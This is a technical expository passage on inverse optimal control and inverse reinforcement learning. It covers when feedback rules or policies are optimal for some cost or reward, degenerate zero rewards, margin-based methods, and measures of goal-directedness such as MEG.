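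Kalman's general condition, for systems dx/dt = Ax + Bu with a single control and a stabilizing rule u = −Kx, uses a quantity called the return difference. Imagine cutting the feedback loop at the control and feeding in a sine wave of frequency ω. The wave passes through the system and the feedback rule and comes back altered. The return difference is the wave that went in minus the wave that came back. Apart from some technical conditions, the rule is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when this difference is at least as large as the original wave at every frequency:

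|1 + K(iωI − A)⁻¹B| ≥ 1

In our example, the square of the left side is (ω² + (k − 1)²)/(ω² + 1), which is at least 1 exactly when k is at least 2.

Physically, feedback that satisfies the condition never amplifies a disturbance to the control, and an engineer can check this without knowing anything about costs. Suppose a constant force of 1 pushes on our system. With a gain of 1.5, x settles at 2 and the control at −3, so the net push is −2, twice the size of the disturbance. With a gain of 3, x settles at 0.5 and the control at −1.5, so the net push is −0.5, half the size of the disturbance.

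With several controls, the restriction is stronger. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) uses a condition from Jameson and Kreindler's 1973 work that requires, among other things, the matrix KB to be symmetric. Suppose each of two controls acts directly on a different quantity, and the cost of effort is the sum of the squared controls. The first control must then react to the second quantity exactly as strongly as the second control reacts to the first quantity. A rule with coefficients picked at random would almost certainly violate this condition.

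The condition changes again if the controller acts in separate steps, as *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems* discusses. Suppose the next value of x is x + u, so that gains between 0 and 2 stabilize the system. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) gives equations for the discrete-time case, from which q = k²/(1 − k) follows. Gains from 1 to 2 fail here too, but this time because they overshoot the target at every step, which wastes effort. In the continuous version, dx/dt = u, q = k², so every stabilizing gain meets the condition.

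### Negative weights, cross terms and discounting

If we allow q to be negative and consider only controls that bring x back to zero, every stabilizing gain is optimal for some q, so the test no longer rules any of them out. For example, the rewritten cost shows that a gain of 1.5 is optimal for q = −0.75. But we have to impose the return to zero separately, since otherwise the controller could lower its cost without limit by letting x grow, and this puts part of the goal in the constraint rather than in the cost.

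Cross terms, which multiply x by u, remove the restriction even if the cost must be positive whenever x or u isn't zero. For our system, consider the cost

(u + x)² + (k − 1)²x²

Since u + x is dx/dt, this cost penalizes the rate at which x changes instead of control effort. The optimal rate is −(k − 1)x, so u = −kx. Every gain k above 1 is therefore optimal for some cost of this form. For k = 1.5, the cost is (u + x)² + x²/4.

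Zanon and Bemporad prove that this holds for every discrete-time linear system, with any number of controls, and note that it also holds in continuous time. One of their proofs starts with a cost proportional to (u + Kx)², which is the matching reward with its sign reversed. In growth theory, concavity excludes the matching reward for every rule that isn't a straight line. Feedback rules in linear control are straight lines, so a similar requirement excludes none of their matching rewards, and any exclusion must come from the ban on cross terms.

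Zanon and Bemporad count it as an advantage that every stabilizing rule fits some cost. They work on model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans ahead by minimizing a cost subject to constraints, such as a maximum speed. An engineer may already have a well-tuned linear rule and want the new controller to behave identically whenever the constraints don't affect its plan. Earlier methods without cross terms could match some rules only approximately.

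They also warn that the procedure can seem to succeed for a rule that doesn't stabilize the system. In their example, the next state is 0.9x + 0.1u, and the rule u = 2x makes x grow by 10% per step. The engineer may find a positive cost that appears to match this rule, but the controller that minimizes that cost uses u = 0.09x, which shrinks x by about 9% per step.

Discounting weakens the test as well. If we weight costs at time t by e^(−rt), the condition for our continuous system becomes

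q = k² − (2 − r)k

and any gain above 2 − r is optimal for some positive q. At r = 0.8, a gain of 1.5 passes with q = 0.45. At r = 1, every stabilizing gain passes, and at higher discount rates so do some gains that let x drift away from the target. An impatient controller puts up with a larger deviation later to save effort now, much as an impatient planner puts up with cycles.

### Defending the form of the reward

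An observer can use these results to dispute a claim that behavior is optimal only if they have a reason for the restrictions that doesn't come from the behavior itself. Growth theorists justify concavity by noting that an extra unit of consumption usually matters less to someone who already consumes a lot, and that an extra machine usually adds less output when there are already many machines. But this argument fails where there are large fixed costs. Half a bridge is worth less than half as much as a whole one, so a planner who builds bridges may sensibly do nothing for years and then invest heavily, which no concave reward would make optimal.

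The discount factor needs similar support, and it depends on the length of a step. Suppose interest rates suggest that a planner discounts by about 5% a year. No concave reward can then produce a three-year cycle in a single kind of capital, because 0.95 is far above 0.382. But if the planner revises the capital stock only once a generation, with steps of at least 19 years, the discount factor per step falls below 0.382 and a three-step cycle becomes possible.

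In control, the equivalent question is what the controller is penalized for. If the penalty is for fuel use, it depends on u, and there is no reason for a cross term. If the vehicle carries passengers who get sick when it moves quickly, a penalty on speed is reasonable, and in our system that penalty contains a cross term.

Engineers often don't need an answer, because they aren't testing anyone. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System*, a 2024 paper on moving a tank of liquid, describes inverse optimality as constructing feedback rules that minimize a cost that is "meaningful though not given a priori". For linear systems, it counts a cost as meaningful if it is the sum of separate quadratic terms for the state and the control, with no cross terms. An engineer who chooses the rule and the cost together can't infer the controller's purpose from the fact that they match.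 An observer who measures a gain of 1.5 can learn something about that purpose if they have separate evidence that the controller's cost function penalizes fuel use and has no discounting, and that they have the right model of the system being controlled.

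## Ways to rule out the zero reward

Kalman's cost qx² + u² can't be zero everywhere, because u² is positive whenever the control u is nonzero. Most other restrictions allow the zero reward, which depends only on the state, is concave, and is as simple as a reward can be. Every behavior maximizes the zero reward, so under these restrictions "this agent maximizes a reward" excludes no behavior unless a separate rule bars the zero reward and others like it.

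### Rewards that change nothing

We have already seen one disguised example in the two-room world, with rewards of −1, −10, 0 and 9. The same recipe produces all the others. Choose a number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state, and let

R(s, a) = γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Adding a term of this kind to an existing reward is known as potential shaping, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* traces to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues. As in that example, the terms cancel along a history except for the start state's potential, so shaping changes every policy's value by the same amount and leaves the ranking alone. If we start from the zero reward, all policies still tie afterwards.

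Constant rewards are a special case. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10c in every state gives a reward of c on every step.

If every policy reaches every state, no other reward on states and actions is degenerate. Suppose all policies tie. Then every action is optimal in every state, so the value V of each state satisfies V(s) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] whichever action we pick. Rearranging gives the formula above, with Φ = −V. (A reward that also depends on the next state can shift amounts between possible next states, as long as the average for each action stays the same.)

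A reward in the two-room world consists of four numbers, but a degenerate one is determined by only two, the potentials of A and B. A reward drawn at random is therefore almost never degenerate. The problem remains, though, because an observer who searches for rewards that fit a policy will always find the degenerate ones among them.

Excluding constant rewards is not enough either. If the agent alternates between states X and Y whatever it does, a reward of 5 in X and 0 in Y does not affect its choices.

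A reward can also be degenerate in one environment and not in another. Suppose we attach −1, −10, 0 and 9 to button presses and then swap what the buttons do. Settling in B is then worth 85, settling in A is worth −95, and the other two policies are each worth −5. If we instead compute the reward from the room the agent reaches, using γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), it stays degenerate after the swap.

### Why no experiment excludes them

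An agent with a constant reward, such as zero, may act exactly like an agent that wants to be in room A. Amin and Singh point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no number of experiments can rule out the zero reward.

They also show that if a method for inferring rewards always recognizes an indifferent agent, it must get some other agent wrong, because the two can leave identical records. Amin and Singh therefore change the definition of success. The method must recover the true reward up to its scale and an added constant, unless the true reward is constant, in which case any answer counts as correct.

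This rule is sensible for an experimenter who already knows that the agent has a goal and only needs to find out what it is. It doesn't help someone who doubts that the agent is maximizing anything, because it assumes that the agent is maximizing something.

Behavior can count against indifference only if we assume something about how indifferent agents behave. For example, if an indifferent agent tossed a fair coin at every step, its actions would match the policy of settling in A 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. Such a match would be good evidence against indifference, but only under the coin-toss assumption, which doesn't follow from the zero reward.

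### Unique optima and margins

The simplest way to rule out the zero reward is to require that the agent's policy be the only optimal one. As we have seen, the two settling policies can meet this requirement with rewards that depend only on the room, and all four deterministic policies can meet it if rewards can also depend on actions.

This excludes some good rewards, such as −1 for leaving B and 0 for everything else, which makes the agent indifferent in room A. We could require only that some policy do worse than the observed one. But no reward would meet that requirement for an agent that randomizes in both rooms, because all its actions would have to be optimal, so no policy could do worse.

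Uniqueness also lets in rewards that are barely different from zero, such as a thousandth of a point per switch. We could ask for a margin of at least 1 between the observed policy and the next best, but as with the gap in Alice's linear program, a margin means something only once we fix the scale. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible margins are:

| Policy | Reward depends on room | Reward depends on room and action |
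|---|---|---|
| Settle in A | 9 | 10 |
| Settle in B | 9 | 10 |
| Always stay | 0 | 1 |
| Always switch | 0 | 19 |

In the last column, the policy-matching reward, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, achieves the maximum for every policy. Always switching scores far higher than the others because both settling policies soon stop switching and so disagree with it on almost every step. Always staying scores badly because a settling policy disagrees with it on at most one step. The margin mostly reflects how different the alternatives are, so a margin of 19 is not evidence of a strong purpose.

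Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* adds up the margins in the individual states instead. A state's margin is the value lost by deviating once to the best alternative action. The method chooses the state-only reward that maximizes the sum of these margins minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. According to slides from Brown University (2024), the rewards also need an upper bound, since otherwise the total can grow without limit. The penalty encourages rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

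To see how this works, suppose the agent in the ten-room building always goes to room 1 and stays there. Deviating costs it the difference between the reward in room 1 and the reward in the room it visits instead. Raising the reward in room 1 by a small amount adds ten times that amount to the total, one for each room, and costs λ times that amount in penalty. To get the same gain by lowering the other rewards, we have to lower all nine, which costs 9λ. With rewards between −1 and 1, the best reward is therefore:

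- 1 in room 1 and −1 elsewhere if λ is below 10/9
- 1 in room 1 and 0 elsewhere if λ is between 10/9 and 10
- 0 everywhere if λ is above 10

With a moderate penalty, the method returns the reward most people would guess, but with a heavy one it returns the zero reward again. If the agent always stays put in the two-room world, the method returns the zero reward for any positive λ, because only constant rewards fit that behavior and zero is the smallest of them.

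According to IISc's *Lecture 23*, maximum-margin planning, by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, belongs to the same family. It requires a larger margin over policies that differ more from the observed one, and chooses the smallest reward that meets these requirements. Suppose we measure difference by the discounted number of steps on which a policy does something the observed policy wouldn't. For an agent that settles in A, always staying and always switching each differ by 5, and settling in B differs by 10. The smallest reward on rooms that meets all three requirements is about 0.56 in A and −0.56 in B.

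If the reward can depend on actions, the matching reward meets every such requirement exactly. It gives 1 for each step of agreement, so a policy that differs on 5 discounted steps gets 5 instead of 10. The required margins fix the scale, so the observer doesn't have to choose a bound, but they don't rule out any deterministic policy.

### Beating a policy known to be worse

The observer may know of a policy that the agent would consider bad. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, choose the reward function with values between −1 and 1 that gives the observed policy the largest advantage over the bad one. They suggest using a random policy as the bad one, since acting at random is rarely optimal unless all actions are equally good.

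If the agent settles in A, this method gives a reward of 1 for staying in A and −1 for everything else. The matching reward would also reward the agent for leaving B. Here leaving B gets −1 because the random policy does it more often than the agent does, but the agent still leaves B to reach A. This method's reward function looks more like a goal than a list of approved actions. If the agent always switches, though, the method returns the matching reward, with an advantage of 10.

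The result depends on which bad policy we choose for the comparison. Suppose the agent settles in A and we use "always stay" as the bad policy. Both policies stay when the agent is in A, so comparing them doesn't constrain the reward for leaving it. The program can then return a reward of 1 for leaving A, which makes always switching as good as settling in A.

Kim and colleagues also use people's judgments about pairs of histories. If someone says that one history is better than another by at least some amount, the zero reward no longer fits. This avoids Amin and Singh's result by using evidence other than the agent's behavior. It doesn't always work, because judgments can conflict. If one person prefers the first history and another prefers the second, any reward that ranks one above the other is wrong about one of the answers, and a method that minimizes the largest error may return the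 zero reward. Kim and colleagues therefore allow some error. In their simulations with ten states and two actions, adding such judgments to recorded behavior improved the results, and judgments of how much better one history was helped more than judgments of only which was better.

### Agents that use every optimal action

We can also assume that the agent takes each optimal action at least some of the time, instead of excluding degenerate rewards directly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* calls such a policy maximally supportive. Under a degenerate reward, the agent would be indifferent between actions and would take every action in every state, so one action that it never takes in some state is enough to rule out all degenerate rewards.

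The assumption rules out a reward of exactly zero, but it still allows many different rewards, including some that are nearly zero. We can choose any value for each state and any positive loss for each unused action. For example, if the agent always switches, we could give both rooms a value of 0 and make the loss from staying a thousandth of a point.

This assumption is also doubtful for real agents. Someone with two equally good routes to work may take the same one every day out of habit, and an observer who relies on the assumption would conclude that they dislike the other.

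### Choosing among the rewards that are left

The matching reward passes every test of uniqueness and margin, so an observer can exclude it only by restricting the reward in some other way. One option is to let the reward depend only on the state, but if the state includes the agent's last action, such a reward can still favor switching. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In the two-room world, if the only feature is whether the agent is in A, neither always staying nor always switching can be strictly optimal.

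Another option is to prefer rewards with short descriptions. The ten-room building has ten billion deterministic policies, so specifying one takes about 33 bits. Specifying a reward of 1 in a single room takes about 3.3 bits, but only ten policies have such a reward. For nearly all the others, the matching reward takes as many bits to describe as the policy itself, so describing the policy by its reward saves no bits. This rule also can't exclude simple habits like "always switch", because they have simple matching rewards, such as 1 per switch.

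A Bayesian would put a prior over rewards and infer which ones are likely given the behavior. As we saw with rewards on rooms, drawing each reward uniformly between −1 and 1 favors some policies over others. If the rewards can also depend on actions, always switching is optimal about ten times as often as always staying.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli) constructs a prior without this bias, under which every deterministic policy is equally likely to be optimal. It then averages all the rewards that fit the observed policy. If the policy reaches every state, the average equals the policy-matching reward up to scale and an added constant.

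We can see why by splitting each reward into two parts. The first comes from the values of the states and has the form of potential shaping. These values are as likely to be positive as negative, so this part averages to zero. The second is the loss from taking each action, which is zero for the agent's own actions and has the same average for all the others. The average reward is therefore one number for the agent's actions and a lower number for the rest, so it only records what the agent did. A prior that treats all policies alike can't make any policy less likely than another.

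*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* similarly assumes that, for a fixed goal, each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Learning which of four policies is optimal would then give an observer exactly two bits of information about the environment. Under the zero reward it would give none, since every policy is optimal in every environment.

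The observer can't always report every reward that fits instead of choosing one. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) shows that no method can estimate this whole set efficiently when the state space is large, even in environments with a convenient linear structure.

### Counting the rewards that fit

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) gives each policy a score, whereas the approaches so far either accept or reject a policy or select a reward. The score is the probability of generating the policy by drawing a random reward and then a policy that is optimal for it, divided by the probability of generating it by drawing a policy directly at random.

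When rewards in the two-room example are drawn at random, settling in A is optimal half the time. A random choice among the four deterministic policies picks it a quarter of the time, so its score is 1/2 ÷ 1/4 = 2. Always staying and always switching each score 0. The zero reward doesn't affect these scores, because randomly drawn rewards are almost never all zero.

The scores change a lot if rewards can depend on actions. Xu and Rivera also consider sparse rewards, which are zero for most transitions, as a stand-in for simple ones. The last column below uses a single non-zero reward, for one action in one room, and splits credit equally among tied policies.

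| Policy | Rewards on rooms | Rewards on rooms and actions | One non-zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in A | 2 | 1.36 | 1 |
| Settle in B | 2 | 1.36 | 1 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1.17 | 1.5 |

Always switching has the highest score in the last column because it is the best policy whether the reward is for leaving A or for leaving B. Xu and Rivera suggest another measure, the score for sparse rewards divided by the score for ordinary ones. Always staying ranks first on this measure, at about 4.3, because it is rarely optimal for ordinary rewards but can tie for optimal under many sparse ones.

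In larger environments, nobody can list all the rewards, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to tell which method produced a policy. If the two methods are equally common and the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward, the score is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 80% gives a score of 4.

They tested this on 10,000 random environments with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Transitions were deterministic, and every state had an action that kept the agent there. They computed optimal policies for half of the environments and drew random policies for the other half. The most useful feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could reach. Policies with high scores stayed in place less often and kept more states within reach. A neural network did no better than a simple logistic classifier.

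The last column of the table follows the same pattern, with the score falling as the policy stays in more rooms. This makes sense when rewards are scattered at random, because an agent usually has to travel to reach a good one. But a classifier trained this way may give a high score to an agent that paces back and forth and a low score to one that is already at its goal.

Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned language models on either a few random tokens of each text or all of them, as an analogy to sparse and ordinary rewards. A classifier could use a model's internal activity to tell which training it had received, including on a second set of mathematics problems. The two kinds of training therefore affect internal activity differently, but this doesn't show that the models trained on fewer tokens were more goal-directed.

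Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goals leave recognizable traces. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the networks' raw weights identified the task no better than chance. Tasks are hard to identify from raw weights, though, because networks that behave identically can have very different weights.

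### Scoring a reward by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a utility function predicts what the agent does. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For each level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. The level isn't fixed in advance, so an agent can be incompetent and still have a goal. They then choose the policy from this list that best predicts the agent's actions, and compare it with guessing uniformly:

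MEG = E[log(predicted probability of the action) − log(1/number of actions)]

with one such term for every decision.

Their example is a mouse that smells cheese on the left or the right and goes one way. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, and the utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best prediction is then an 80% chance of going toward the cheese. Its average log probability is 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. (So does a mouse that always runs away from it, unless we give a minus sign to agents that do worse than chance.)

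A constant utility scores 0 for every agent. All policies achieve the same expected utility, and the most random of them is uniform guessing, which is the baseline MEG uses for comparison. MEG therefore doesn't need to exclude the zero reward, which it treats as a prediction of random behavior, much like the coin-tossing assumption above.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that if there is no cheese, every strategy is optimal, so a wandering mouse looks like one searching for cheese. They add that 0 is then the highest possible score, which makes all behaviors equally goal-directed. But equal scores of 0 seem right, since behavior that can't affect the cheese is no evidence of wanting it. They also imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, and think the result depends on how we model the situation. As long as both directions have the same utility, the definition also gives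 0.

In the two-room world, if the utility is a sum of rewards for being in each room, MEG gives the settling policies 0.69 for every decision that affects a later room, and gives the other two policies 0. With such a utility, the predicted chance of going to A next is the same from both rooms, as in the model of noisy choices. An agent that always stays, or always switches, goes to A from one room and to B from the other. It starts in each room half the time, so no single probability predicts its choices better than 50% does.

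MEG also depends on the agent's abilities. Suppose the mouse's sense of smell is so poor that it can't be right more than 80% of the time. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures performance on a given task relative to what the agent's abilities allow, with 0 for random performance and 1 for full use of those abilities. If the mouse reaches 80%, it scores 1 on that measure and 0.19 on MEG. A constant reward has no sensible score on this scale, because random performance is also the best possible.

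### When any utility function is allowed

When the agent's utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions. They tested this on a small windy grid with a cliff along one edge and a goal in the corner. As they made the policy more random, its score fell, both for the true reward and for the highest-scoring state-based reward they could find.

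They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true reward fell, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. But the score for the best reward stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a reward for only those squares predicted its route better and scored higher than the true reward, even though the agent's actual goal was broader. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly object to all such measures because behavior may not reveal whether a mouse wants cheese or only this piece of cheese.

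The class of utility functions matters most when it is very large. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if utility can depend freely on the agent's own actions. They recommend defining utility without those actions, for instance over only the states of an MDP.

In the two-room world, that isn't enough if utility can be any function of the whole sequence of rooms, because the sequence reveals every action except the last. Always staying gets the maximum score with a utility of 1 for never changing rooms and 0 otherwise, and always switching gets it with a utility of 1 for changing rooms every time and 0 otherwise. These policies score 0 only if the utility is a sum of separate rewards for each room, as before.

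For policies that randomize, allowing every reward on states and actions turns MEG into a measure of predictability. As we saw with noisy choices, the logarithm of a policy's own action probabilities is a reward that reproduces the policy exactly. The score is then its maximum possible value minus the entropy of the agent's choices, so equally predictable agents get the same score. The mouse's score of 0.19 is 0.69 minus its entropy of 0.50. A mouse that went left 80% of the time, wherever the cheese was, would also score 0.19.

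Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for learning from recorded behavior. If the allowed rewards are the scaled logarithms of the action probabilities in some class of policies, a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning is equivalent to fitting a policy from that class directly to the data. The reward adds information only if the observer restricts it in some other way, such as by requiring it to be sparse or a weighted sum of a few features.
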